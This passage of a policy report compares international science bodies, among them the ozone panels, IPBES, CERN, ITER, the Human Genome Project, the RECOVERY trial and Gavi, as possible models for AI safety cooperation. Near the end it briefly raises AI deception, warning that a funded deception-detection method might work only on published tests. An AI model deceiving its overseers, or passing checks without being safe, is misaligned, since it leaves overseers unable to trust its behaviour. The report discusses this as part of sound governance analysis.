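The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phasing out chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also requires them to review the controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments, which three panels provide. One panel covers atmospheric science, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses whether users can do without a given chemical, how soon, and at what cost.

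Journals rarely cover practical questions such as whether a factory can clean circuit boards without a CFC solvent. The people who know tend to work in factories, so the panel recruits them. Its technical committees include engineers from chemical manufacturers and their customers, as well as academics and officials. Members serve as individuals and declare their interests, and governments receive their reports without approving them line by line.

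In 1987, halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, seemed so hard to replace that the protocol only froze their production, while it halved that of CFCs. The committee on halons then found that fighting fires accounted for only a small share of emissions. Far more escaped in tests, training exercises and accidental discharges, which users could reduce without losing any fire protection. These reductions, together with recycling and alternatives for most new equipment, allowed developed countries to stop producing halons at the start of 1994, two years before they stopped producing CFCs.

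Edward Parson's history of the agreement, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives these technical assessments much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out. Companies had reason to send good engineers because controls were already in force and likely to tighten, and a firm that learned early about substitutes could save money or sell the substitutes. Members could also act on the findings quickly, because the protocol lets them bring forward phase-out dates for chemicals already on its list without ratifying a new treaty.

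Progress was harder where firms had no substitute to sell. Methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, was profitable for its producers and convenient for growers, and for years governments requested exemptions that the panel's experts had to judge case by case. AI developers resemble the methyl bromide producers more than the halon users as long as no rule requires them to change. If a company expects a panel's finding that a safeguard is feasible to become a legal duty, it has reason to report that the safeguard is impractical. Once the duty exists and only its details are undecided, the company gains by showing that its own method complies. The ozone model therefore seems to need regulation to be in place before the panel begins its work.

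### Biodiversity and the problem of shared terms

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 and copied much of the IPCC's design, including line-by-line approval. But people who value nature differently would write different reports about the same forest, a problem that climate scientists had largely avoided. An ecologist may value the forest for its species and an economist for the water it filters, while a community living there may see it as an ancestor.

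IPBES members therefore agreed a conceptual framework in 2013, before the main assessments began. It has six linked elements: nature, its benefits to people, human-made assets, institutions and other indirect causes of change, direct causes such as clearing land or overfishing, and a good quality of life. It pairs the scientific labels with terms from other knowledge systems, such as "Mother Earth" for nature. Assessment teams use the six elements to organise their evidence, so that reports on pollinators and soils cover recognisably the same relationships. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that reconciling different kinds of knowledge makes the assessments more complex.

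| | IPCC | Ozone panels | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments approve the summary | Line by line | No | Line by line |
| Main reports appear | Every five to nine years | At least every four years, with yearly technical updates | When members commission them |
| Role of industry experts | Small | Large on the technical panel | Small |
| Main use of the findings | Climate negotiations | Phase-out dates and exemptions | Biodiversity negotiations and national policy |

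A similar framework could help AI safety, whose researchers start from conflicting assumptions and use terms such as "alignment" in different senses. It would let a single report set out what each school expects and which observations would count against those expectations. It would not make the schools agree, and drafting it could take a year or two, during which the field would move on.

### Where the climate analogy fails

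Climate scientists can study the atmosphere without permission. Weather stations, satellites and ice cores in many countries all provide evidence about it, and a group that distrusts one temperature record can build another from the raw data. Researchers outside the developer do not have this freedom with a frontier model, so a panel that only reads published work will miss whatever the developer chose to leave out, however good its procedures are.

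Climate science and AI differ just as much in how fast they change. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. A report that takes seven years to write can still be accurate when it is published if its main estimates change that slowly. The IPCC's sixth assessment began two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Governments approved the last part of the assessment in March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4. An AI assessment written on that schedule would have gone out of date several times before it was published.

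By 1988, climate science was also a mature discipline. Scientists had understood the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century and had measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958. By contrast, Velasco and colleagues argue that there is still no scientific consensus about what AI is and what effects it can have. This difference affects a panel's procedures as well as the content of its reports. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* attributes the IPCC's way of working partly to obstacles specific to climate science, so an AI panel that copied the IPCC's procedures would adopt some that were designed for those obstacles.

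When the IPCC published its first report in 1990, it could not yet say with confidence that people had already warmed the planet. The panel first found a "discernible human influence" on climate in 1995. But its members agreed from the start on the physics and on what to measure, and AI safety lacks that agreement. Anyone can now check the warming projected in the 1990 report against the thermometer record. If a panel forecast that AI models would become "safer" by 2030, nobody would know which measurement to check the forecast against.

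Climate research seldom produces findings that are dangerous to publish, so the IPCC can publish all its evidence. An AI panel could not always do the same, but it could partly follow the example of an older body, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, founded in 1955. Velasco and colleagues explain that the committee has kept to the sources and effects of radiation and left standards to other bodies. It could report on fallout during the Cold War without discussing how to build a bomb. An AI panel could likewise publish how often safeguards fail and keep the methods of attack confidential, but its readers would have to take more on trust.

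The two fields are more alike on the last of the five comparison questions, whether sponsors gain by going alone. Rich countries already carry out their own climate assessments, so they mainly use the IPCC to get an account that other governments have also accepted. They could want the same for AI. In the climate case, members have caused more trouble by staying and withholding consent than by leaving, as the dispute over the timetable shows.

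Defenders of the analogy can point out that the IPCC also writes special reports on narrower subjects, without waiting for its main report. The best-known one, on warming of 1.5°C, took about two and a half years from the decision to write it in April 2016 to approval in October 2018. That is quick for the IPCC but slow for AI. The special report on cities, the only one planned for the current cycle, had its third authors' meeting in January 2026, according to the IPCC's *Progress Report WGI* (2026). Governments expect to consider it in March 2027. Other panels are faster. Velasco and colleagues cite the International Resource Panel, a United Nations body that issues some reports in under a year. The new UN scientific panel on AI has to report annually.

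Software might shorten the work further. Buck and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can complete systematic literature reviews in hours instead of months. But they stress that the IPCC's value lies partly in the discussions through which hundreds of researchers, and then governments, reach a shared view. Faster reviews would also do little to resolve the timetable dispute, which is not held up by literature searches.

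The ozone panels are the better precedent for access to private information, since they obtained knowledge that only companies had. However, they needed engineers' advice about products and processes, which firms could provide without giving the panels access to their factories. Experts from AI companies could similarly tell a panel which safeguards are practical and what they cost. But to judge whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous, the panel would need to examine the model or trust the firm that built it.

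### Whether an IPCC for AI would be a mistake

There is a case against governments setting up a faithful copy of the IPCC for AI, even if they could overcome all these difficulties.

A panel on AI would take up a great deal of scarce labour. The field has an estimated 600 full-time technical researchers, while the sixth climate assessment had 782 authors. Authorship is part-time, and an AI panel would also draw on economists, lawyers and computer scientists from outside the safety field. Even so, it would need the most experienced safety researchers to spend time, for years, summarising experiments instead of running them. The IPCC does stimulate research. Hughes credits it with a significant increase in investment in climate science, and its reports identify gaps for others to fill. In AI safety the largest gaps are already well known, and they remain open more because people and access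 are short than because nobody has identified them.

An official consensus could also come too early. If the panel's first report declared some approach sound, funders and regulators would rely on that judgement, and a statement negotiated by 190 governments is hard to withdraw. The danger is greatest in a field whose leading ideas may turn out to be wrong. Calibrated language helps only a little, because people tend to leave out "low confidence" when they cite a finding in a speech.

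The most serious objection to expert panels is that they can delay regulation. Once governments treat a panel's report as the proper basis for regulation, opponents can ask to wait for the report, and a consensus rule lets them prolong the wait. Climate negotiators at least had decades to absorb such delays. If dangerous AI systems could appear within a few years, a panel that made it respectable to do nothing until its second report might be worse than having no panel.

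These objections apply much more to some designs than to others. Delay and premature consensus come mainly from letting governments control the wording and the schedule. Governments never controlled the wording of the ozone panels' reports, and they do not control the wording of the International AI Safety Report. A small panel that reports often and records disagreement would also use less labour. Proposals such as the "Commission on Frontier AI" draw on the IPCC's prestige without necessarily copying its procedure, which is probably wise.

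Such a panel would lose what Hughes values most, the officials who feel bound by a text because they argued over it. That loss may be acceptable, because government ownership of the findings matters most when states are about to negotiate a treaty and need to start from the same facts, as they did in 1990. There is no comparable treaty negotiation on AI safety research, and researchers still have to discover most of the facts.

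## History of shared physics facilities: CERN and ITER

When research needs equipment that no single sponsor can afford, states have sometimes built a shared facility. People usually cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a success and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, as a warning. Both have rich members, a treaty and excellent scientists, so none of these can explain why CERN has done so much better.

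### CERN's founding rules

European states set up a provisional council in February 1952 to plan a joint laboratory, CERN, and the permanent treaty came into force in September 1954 with twelve members. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that the states acted because physicists were leaving for the United States and no European country could match American or Soviet research alone.

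CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) restricts the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research. It excludes work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. It also lets members withhold any information whose release they think would harm their security. Nuclear physics was then among the most sensitive sciences, and governments could pool part of it because they had first agreed which part to keep to themselves.

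Each CERN member state can send two delegates to the Council, by custom a scientist and a government official, but has only one vote. The Council approves research programmes, adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority and appoints the director-general. It must agree unanimously to admit a new member. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years. For 2026 CERN lists 25 member states, which together owe 1,232 million Swiss francs. Germany's share is 20.4% and Estonia's 0.2%. Associate members such as India and Brazil add about 44 million. Member states have equal votes, but some recommendations of the Finance Committee, including the one on CERN's annual report, need the support of states that pay at least 51% of contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58%, so the other 21 members cannot reach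 51% without at least one of them.

The convention also discourages states from waiting while others pay. A state that joins late must contribute to equipment that existing members have already bought. Slovenia, which became a full member in June 2025, owed a special payment of 4.1 million francs, or 1.25 times its annual contribution. For a new programme, the Council can set a minimum period during which participants may not leave, to protect members from a partner abandoning a half-built machine. It can also limit spending in that period so that no member is committed to unlimited costs.

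### The laboratory and the experiments

CERN builds and runs accelerators, but physicists from other institutions build most of the detectors that record the collisions. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) puts total spending at 1,398 million francs. About 305 million went to the accelerator programme, and only 18 million, excluding upgrades, went to ATLAS. ATLAS is one of the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide.

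*Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* (Wells, 2022) describes how a large LHC experiment is approved and monitored. A group of physicists proposes a detector, and a committee of independent experts reviews the proposal. CERN's Research Board then weighs the science against the money and support it would require, and the Council gives final approval through its spending plan. Each institute or its funding agency signs a memorandum of understanding that lists what it will deliver. Twice a year the funding agencies meet to check the accounts, while the expert committee compares progress with agreed milestones.

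The memorandum is not legally binding. Nordberg (2022), in *How do Large Collaborations Work?*, compares the ATLAS version to a potluck party. Institutes volunteered to build particular parts, and everyone paid into a common fund for whatever nobody had offered. The agreed construction cost was 475 million francs at 1995 prices, excluding the institutes' own labour, and there was no central reserve for overruns. CERN paid only about 15% of the cost of the LHC experiments, according to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015).

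ATLAS has more than 5,500 members at over 170 institutions in 40 countries, according to *The Collaboration*. It has no chief executive. Its board, on which every institute has one vote, elects a spokesperson for two years, renewable once. The spokesperson cannot give orders to universities in other countries, so working groups compare technical options and recommend one, and managers seek consensus before the board decides. Nordberg advises leaving hard decisions as late as the schedule allows, because there is usually more evidence by then.

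According to *Particle Physics in International Collaboration*, the penalty for failing to deliver is loss of reputation, which is a heavy penalty in a small field. Members are also rewarded with access to all of the collaboration's data. According to *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, Italy had 160 scientists in ALICE, another LHC experiment, and paid well over 20% of the construction funding. Cuba had four scientists and contributed 45,000 francs, but it had the same right to the results as Italy.

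Concern for their reputation would restrain AI safety researchers less than it restrains particle physicists, who have few other places to work if they fall out with the collaborations. An AI researcher who lets down a consortium can take a better-paid job at a company.

### How ITER divided its reactor

ITER is designed to fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, inside a doughnut-shaped steel vessel surrounded by superconducting magnets. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU, as host, covers 45.5% of the cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by supplying components. Each member has a "domestic agency", legally independent of the central ITER Organization, that hires companies to make its share. The central organization specifies, checks and assembles the parts. Members accepted this arrangement because their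 industries would learn how to build fusion reactors.

In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, written soon after he became ITER's director-general in 2015, Bigot uses the vacuum vessel to show what went wrong. Europe was then to make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea two. The manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances, and each had to build and test its own mock-ups. The central team would then have to join the sectors. Any change to one part affected others, so the team had to negotiate it with the agencies, which then negotiated with their suppliers. Bigot estimated that this process had already cost tens of millions of euros. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes or a reserve fund to pay for solutions, so members argued over who should pay.

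Europe eventually made five sectors and South Korea four. The edges to be welded together then needed correction, and 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that the repairs took three years and ended only in 2026.

ITER's founding agreement requires a management review every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 review. Its summary warned that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control" (*Turmoil at ITER continues*, Physics Today, 2014). The review criticised weak leadership, poor relations with the domestic agencies and the lack of a realistic schedule. ITER's council restricted the full report to a small group, but *The New Yorker* published the summary. The council already knew about many of these problems because an Indian team had raised them in 2011.

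The reviewers also blamed ITER's academic culture, which they said led to long debates and left no one responsible for important decisions (quoted in Claessens 2020, *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*). Physicists at ATLAS also debate at length, so academic culture is probably not the whole explanation. They can end a debate by agreeing among themselves, whereas at ITER any agreement also had to be acceptable to seven agencies and fit their contracts.

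ITER's members also claimed senior posts. Japan won the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site, and the partners later let it name the second. Each member supplied a deputy director-general who ran a department while officially representing his government. CERN's convention forbids its staff to serve both the organization and a government in this way.

Bigot took the job on the condition that he would have authority over the whole project. He set up a board of central and agency managers that met at least monthly, formed joint technical teams, and asked members for a reserve fund. In his experience, an industrial project needs a reserve of about 20% of fabrication costs.

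### Delay, cost and the position in 2026

By 2011 ITER's managers had delayed the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, from 2016 to 2019. They soon moved the date to 2020 and then to 2025, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. In July 2024 they dropped first plasma as a milestone and set the start of research operations for 2034, with fusion of deuterium and tritium in 2039. The new plan added about €5 billion to the project's cost, which had already reached an estimated €15 billion in 2010.

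No one can state ITER's total cost exactly, because each member values its components in its own currency and by its own rules. Members also could not predict their own costs. In 2014, American officials estimated that the country's 9.1% share would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the United States could not set a firm budget, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule. A senator threatened to cut off all US funding.

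Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) puts ITER's total delay at about 18 years. That somewhat overstates the delay, because the early plans were for a brief, largely symbolic plasma in an incomplete machine, while the 2034 date is for a much more complete one. The start of deuterium-tritium fusion has slipped by only four years since the 2016 plan, though that plan was already late.

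The division of work did not cause all of these problems. *IBF2025 ITER Baseline* (2025) attributes the latest revision to late deliveries, poor quality, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Some faults could have happened under any management. For example, mechanical stress and chlorine left over from silver plating together cracked the thermal shield's cooling pipes. To repair them, engineers had to lift an installed module out of the reactor pit.

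The project has gone better since. In July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of nine vessel modules into the pit, almost six months ahead of schedule, and the last vessel sector reached the site on 2 October. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) describes that delivery as the end of a sixteen-year effort. ITER's managers expect to install the final module in mid-2027. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025), the present director-general, Barabaschi, credits the improvement to reorganisation, renegotiated contracts and repairs. His team is measuring itself against a schedule it wrote in 2024, and it still has to install the vessel's internal components. Still, a divided project can evidently recover once someone has the power to run it.

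### Why the records differ

Paying in components does not by itself explain ITER's troubles, because ATLAS did the same.

| | CERN's accelerators | ATLAS detector | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members mostly contribute | Cash | Components | Components |
| Who obtains the parts | CERN | Institutes that will use the data | National agencies, through contractors |
| Legal basis | Treaty | Non-binding memorandum | Treaty |
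| Previous machines | Several, built by CERN | Smaller detectors, built by many of the same institutes | None built by ITER |

An institute that supplied a bad component to ATLAS would have harmed its own research, whereas an ITER contractor is paid to meet a specification and may never use the reactor. The timing of each agreement also mattered. Physicists began work on the ideas behind ATLAS in the 1980s and tested prototypes before signing a memorandum in 1998 to divide the work. ITER's members signed their treaty in 2006, four years before engineers finished the detailed design, so governments had divided the machine before anyone knew exactly how its parts would fit together.

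CERN also grew in steps. Its convention lists two initial accelerators, one modest and one larger, followed by storage rings and then a machine about thirty times more powerful than the minimum required of the larger initial accelerator. By the time CERN built the LHC, it had decades of experience, a permanent staff and a large community of users. ITER had to recruit its staff, finish its design and start construction at roughly the same time.

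National industries benefit from CERN, which monitors how much of its spending goes to firms in each member state. In 2025 it classed two countries as very poorly balanced for supplies, down from nine in 2022. It corrects imbalances gradually through purchasing and does not reserve a section of the accelerator for each country.

CERN has also had failures and delays. An electrical fault disabled the LHC nine days after it started in 2008, and repairs took more than a year. Components from American and Japanese partners are now arriving late for the LHC's upgrade. A fusion reactor is also harder to build than another accelerator and has to satisfy a nuclear regulator, so comparing CERN and ITER cannot prove which difference between them mattered most.

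Central control does not guarantee success either. The United States began building a larger collider than the LHC, the Superconducting Super Collider, mostly on its own, and Congress cancelled it in 1993. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* quotes Nigel Lockyer, then director of the American laboratory Fermilab, who concluded from this that foreign partners need real influence over a project if they are to help pay for it.

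### Where the physics analogy fails

Several proposals call for a "CERN for AI", but their purposes differ so much that RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts under the name. Wright worries that the comparison makes people wrongly think they know how to build such an institution, and the five comparison questions give good reason for that worry.

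CERN's members stay partly because the LHC is unique and cannot be moved, so a country that left would lose its place in the field. Members would have much less reason to stay in a shared computing centre for AI safety, because they could buy or rent chips elsewhere. However, safety researchers cannot buy access to unreleased frontier models. To offer that access, the centre would need developers to supply the models or would have to train its own, which would make it another AI developer, with the costs and rivalries that involves.

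A shared computing centre for AI research could be built faster than CERN's ATLAS detector, which took about two decades from the first informal plans to completion. The questions ATLAS was designed to answer were still worth asking at the end because protons do not change, but no AI project could wait that long. A computing centre can open with a few thousand chips and replace them every few years. The treaty need not take a decade either. CERN's founders needed about two and a half years to get from the provisional agreement to the permanent organisation, and the provisional council did much of the planning in the meantime.

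Security is a bigger obstacle. CERN can welcome thousands of visiting scientists because it has few results to hide. If all 5,500 members of ATLAS could download a frontier model's weights instead of collision data, one careless or dishonest member could leak them. CERN's founders dealt with sensitive knowledge by excluding military work, but safety research is harder to divide this way because so much of it is dual-use.

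Physicists also have an advantage in measurement. Between 2021 and 2025, CERN delivered 29% more collisions to its two largest experiments than it had planned. An AI facility could likewise count the hours of computing it provided, but this would measure its service to researchers, not whether models had become safer. Particle physicists also agree to claim a discovery only when random variation alone would produce so strong a signal less than once in 3.5 million tries. Safety researchers have no such agreed standard, but they could have two independent teams look for the same thing, as the rival experiments ATLAS and CMS did when they both found the Higgs boson in 2012.

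The comparison with CERN is weakest on commercial rivalry. CERN's discoveries are not sold, so no member gains by keeping them to itself. Fusion is a closer parallel. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) cites a count of 66 private fusion projects in February 2026, 35 of them American, alongside 116 public ones. All seven ITER members remain, even though they can now hope to profit from fusion companies of their own. But they agreed to share the work before the fusion industry was large, whereas states founding an AI facility now would do so with the AI industry already in place.

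### What might still transfer

Supporters of the analogy can reply that an AI facility does not need a collider to benefit from CERN's other features. Hoos and Irgens emphasise its treaty, independence, stable public funding and concentration of talent in one place, none of which depends on the physics. However, they want Europe to regain technological independence, which is a different aim from safety, and the same features would help a laboratory build more capable models.

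Cost-sharing would matter most to small countries. Estonia pays CERN about 2 million Swiss francs a year and gets a vote and a place in a laboratory it could not build alone. Most governments cannot afford a first-rate team for testing AI models and might accept similar terms. The United States and China would need another reason to join, such as results that the other side would believe.

CERN is politically neutral only up to a point. Its scientists kept up contacts across the Iron Curtain, but the laboratory ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia remains a full member of ITER. Dividing the reactor's construction among the members made it slow and expensive to build, but it also left each member holding parts that the others needed, which may be one reason the partnership has survived. A facility meant to keep rival states working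 together might therefore accept some of ITER's inefficiency on purpose, while one meant to produce research quickly should take contributions in cash and let its director spend them.

Public funding may also be less essential to independence than Hoos and Irgens suggest. They describe CERN as only publicly funded, but private donors have pledged €860 million towards its proposed next collider, according to Bursa's *Private sector enters, for the first time, into major CERN projects* (2025). However, AI companies that paid for a safety laboratory would have a direct interest in its conclusions, unlike these donors, who will not be selling what the collider finds.

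Concentrating talent is the most attractive of these features and perhaps the hardest to copy. CERN trains young scientists who later take their skills back to their home countries. In 2025, more than 18,000 people applied to its graduate programme and 482 joined. CERN can recruit from a large profession, as just one of its experiments, ATLAS, has about 3,000 scientific authors. AI safety is a much smaller field, so a new laboratory would have to train many of its own researchers to avoid depleting existing teams.

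## History of genome sequencing and public health research partnerships

Biologists and doctors have run very large programmes without moving to a single site. Twenty centres in six countries sequenced the human genome, and doctors in ordinary British hospitals tested treatments for COVID-19 alongside their usual work. Other health bodies do little research themselves but pay for vaccines or arrange the exchange of virus samples. These models are attractive for a field as small as AI safety because none of them has to bring thousands of specialists to one laboratory, as CERN does. But they relied on other conditions, such as an agreed unit of work or a sponsor rich enough to impose rules.

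### Dividing the human genome

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. Its main aim was to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. American planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That sum also paid for better sequencing technology and for work on the mouse, fruit fly and other species, so reading the human sequence cost much less.

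Sequencing machines at the time could read only a few hundred bases at once, so scientists cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 bases, copied each piece in bacteria, and mapped its position on the chromosomes. Each centre took responsibility for a region, often a whole chromosome. It broke its pieces into small random fragments, read every stretch several times, and used software to reassemble the fragments from their overlaps. Technicians then closed the gaps and rechecked doubtful bases. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge sequenced nearly a third of the genome, while a Chinese team that joined in 1999 did about 1%.

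This division worked better than ITER's because the pieces hardly depended on each other. If one centre fell behind on its chromosome, the others could continue with theirs, whereas a badly made sector of ITER's vessel delayed everyone who had to weld parts to it.

The centres agreed to allow no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and the American funders had them recheck samples of each other's work. A common standard also let funders compare costs. In 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concentrated its money on the three most productive university centres it supported.

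The Human Genome Project's leaders chose a definition of "finished" that they could meet with existing machines. The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes. Roughly 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches, was not sequenced until 2022.

### The Bermuda rules

Biologists normally release data when they publish a paper, which may be years after the experiment. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw sequence on the internet immediately, claim no right of first use and seek no patents on it. In practice, they had to release the sequence within a day, whereas the earlier American policy had allowed six months.

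*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily data-sharing rule to the small community of biologists who studied a nematode worm. Those biologists had found that sharing unfinished data helped them catch errors and coordinate their work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm, then argued for the same practice with human DNA. The rule was a management tool as well as a matter of principle, because a centre that had to post its output every day couldn't easily hide that it was behind.

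The project secured daily data release through pressure as well as persuasion. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing, and Maxson Jones and colleagues explain that other countries had to accept the rules to stay in the project. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release. Some scientists feared that premature data would mislead people, or that outsiders would publish the first analysis of sequences they had not produced. The project revised its authorship guidance several times between 1998 and 2003 to address the second concern. From 1998 it also had a commercial rival, Celera, whose restrictions on its gene data had measurable effects on later research.

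AI safety researchers could copy the division of tasks under common standards. They could split up a publicly released model, with each group explaining how one part works. Or they could divide a list of dangerous abilities, with each group writing the tests for one ability under common rules for wording, repetition and grading. The second option is more promising, because a test of hacking skill is useful even if nobody has finished the biology test. The parts of a model, however, interact, so a good account of half of them may explain little of what the model does.

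The Bermuda rules would be harder to copy in AI safety research, because nobody could responsibly post every new way of defeating a model's safeguards within a day of finding it. The field also lacks a sponsor with the leverage that the NIH and Wellcome had, since the companies with the best models do not need research grants.

### One protocol in 176 hospital organisations

When COVID-19 appeared, medical researchers reacted quickly but mostly separately. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counts almost 700 trials in the first 100 days, with a combined planned enrolment of nearly 400,000 people. That would have been enough to answer many questions if the patients had been in fewer trials.

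If 20% of patients die under usual care and a drug would cut that to 15%, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. The median planned enrolment in the treatment arms of randomised COVID-19 trials was 134. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* puts the median target for a whole drug trial at 100, and criticises investigators for avoiding plain outcomes such as death.

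RECOVERY, which Oxford University researchers launched in March 2020, took the opposite approach. It had one protocol, which asked very little of hospital staff:

1. A doctor with a COVID-19 patient obtained consent and entered a few details on a one-page web form.
2. The doctor ruled out any treatment that the hospital lacked or that did not suit the patient.
3. The system assigned the patient at random to one of the remaining treatments or to usual care alone.
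4. Staff completed one more page when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days.

*Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for the Covid-19 trial took 20 minutes. The organisers got the rest of their data from more than 40 national datasets, which they could link through each patient's National Health Service (NHS) number. They could also drop one drug and add another without starting a new trial. Recruitment began nine days after they submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*.

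One of the first drugs tested was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had been off patent for decades. Doctors disagreed about using steroids for COVID-19, and many guidelines advised against them. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that 176 NHS organisations took part and that 11,303 patients entered the trial between 19 March and 8 June 2020. Of these, 2,104 went into the dexamethasone group and 4,321 into the comparison group, which received usual care alone. The table gives the share of each group that died within 28 days.

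| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. Among patients who needed no oxygen, it showed no benefit and may have done harm, though the difference could be due to chance. The organisers announced the result eight days after closing recruitment, and British hospitals began using the drug immediately.

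A single hospital with 50 patients in each group would have expected about 13 deaths without the drug and 11 with it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the hospital could not have discovered that the benefit depended on how ill the patient was. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century* reports that many small COVID-19 trials showed apparent benefits, but larger trials of the same treatments did not find fewer deaths.

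RECOVERY had unusual advantages. Britain has one national health service, and its chief medical officers wrote to hospitals urging them to enrol patients. Because the trial measured deaths, it could also use a simpler design in which patients and doctors knew who was taking dexamethasone. That knowledge could easily bias an opinion about whether someone felt better, but it can hardly bias a record of whether they were alive. By April 2023 the trial had enrolled over 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed medical practice, according to Buccheri and colleagues, some of whom helped run it.

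The equivalent for AI safety is a shared test protocol, but pooling results would help less than it did in medicine. The RECOVERY trial pooled patients because individual hospitals had too few, whereas a laboratory that wants 10,000 answers from a model can usually collect them itself. Joint model tests are still useful for checking whether two teams following the same instructions get the same result.

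Pooling would help much more in studies of people. For example, researchers might want to know whether a model helps beginners complete a difficult laboratory procedure. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, a study needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few institutes could recruit, train and supervise 400 beginners. Ten institutes could do it with 40 volunteers each if they used the same protocol and agreed beforehand on what counts as success.

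### Paying for vaccines that do not yet exist

Gavi, founded in 2000, brings together governments, the World Health Organization, the UN children's fund UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and vaccine makers. UNICEF buys Gavi's vaccines in bulk, so poor countries pay less than they would if they bought separately.

Bulk buying alone does not persuade a company to build a vaccine factory, because the company may fear that once it has spent the money, its customers will insist on a price that barely covers the cost of each dose. An advance market commitment addresses this fear by fixing the price beforehand. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to one for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

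To join, a company promised to supply a set number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it could earn a share of the donors' $1.5 billion in proportion to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could earn $225 million from the fund. The donors paid this as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, so the company received $7 a dose for about the first 64 million. If it sold all 300 million doses over the ten years, it would earn $1.05 billion at the basic price plus the $225 million, an average of $4.25 a dose. If countries had not wanted the vaccine, the donors would have kept most of their money.

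GSK and Pfizer signed on these terms in 2010. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that the resulting programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Kremer helped to devise advance market commitments, so he is not a neutral judge, and the estimate covers the vaccine's total effect, much of which might have occurred without the programme. Both companies' products were close to approval before they signed, so the scheme is better evidence about how to get factories built than about how to get research done. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that donors had overpaid two very profitable companies.

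Payment for results could work for some AI safety problems. Sponsors might promise $50 million for a system that lets outsiders examine a model's internals while provably preventing them from copying its weights. They would pay only if a team succeeded, and would not need to guess in advance which team was best. But they would need to define the result before the work began. WHO was able to specify which strains a pneumococcal vaccine had to cover and how many doses a child should need, but a sponsor who asked for "a method that detects deception" might receive one that detects it only in the published tests.

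The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of vaccines for diseases with little commercial market. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum founded it in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. CEPI covers costs in advance, because a promise to buy a vaccine in ten years is little help to a small laboratory that has to pay salaries now, and it accepts that many projects will fail. In January 2020 it funded three COVID-19 vaccine projects, including Moderna's, within two weeks of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Advance funding suits uncertain alignment research better than a prize would.

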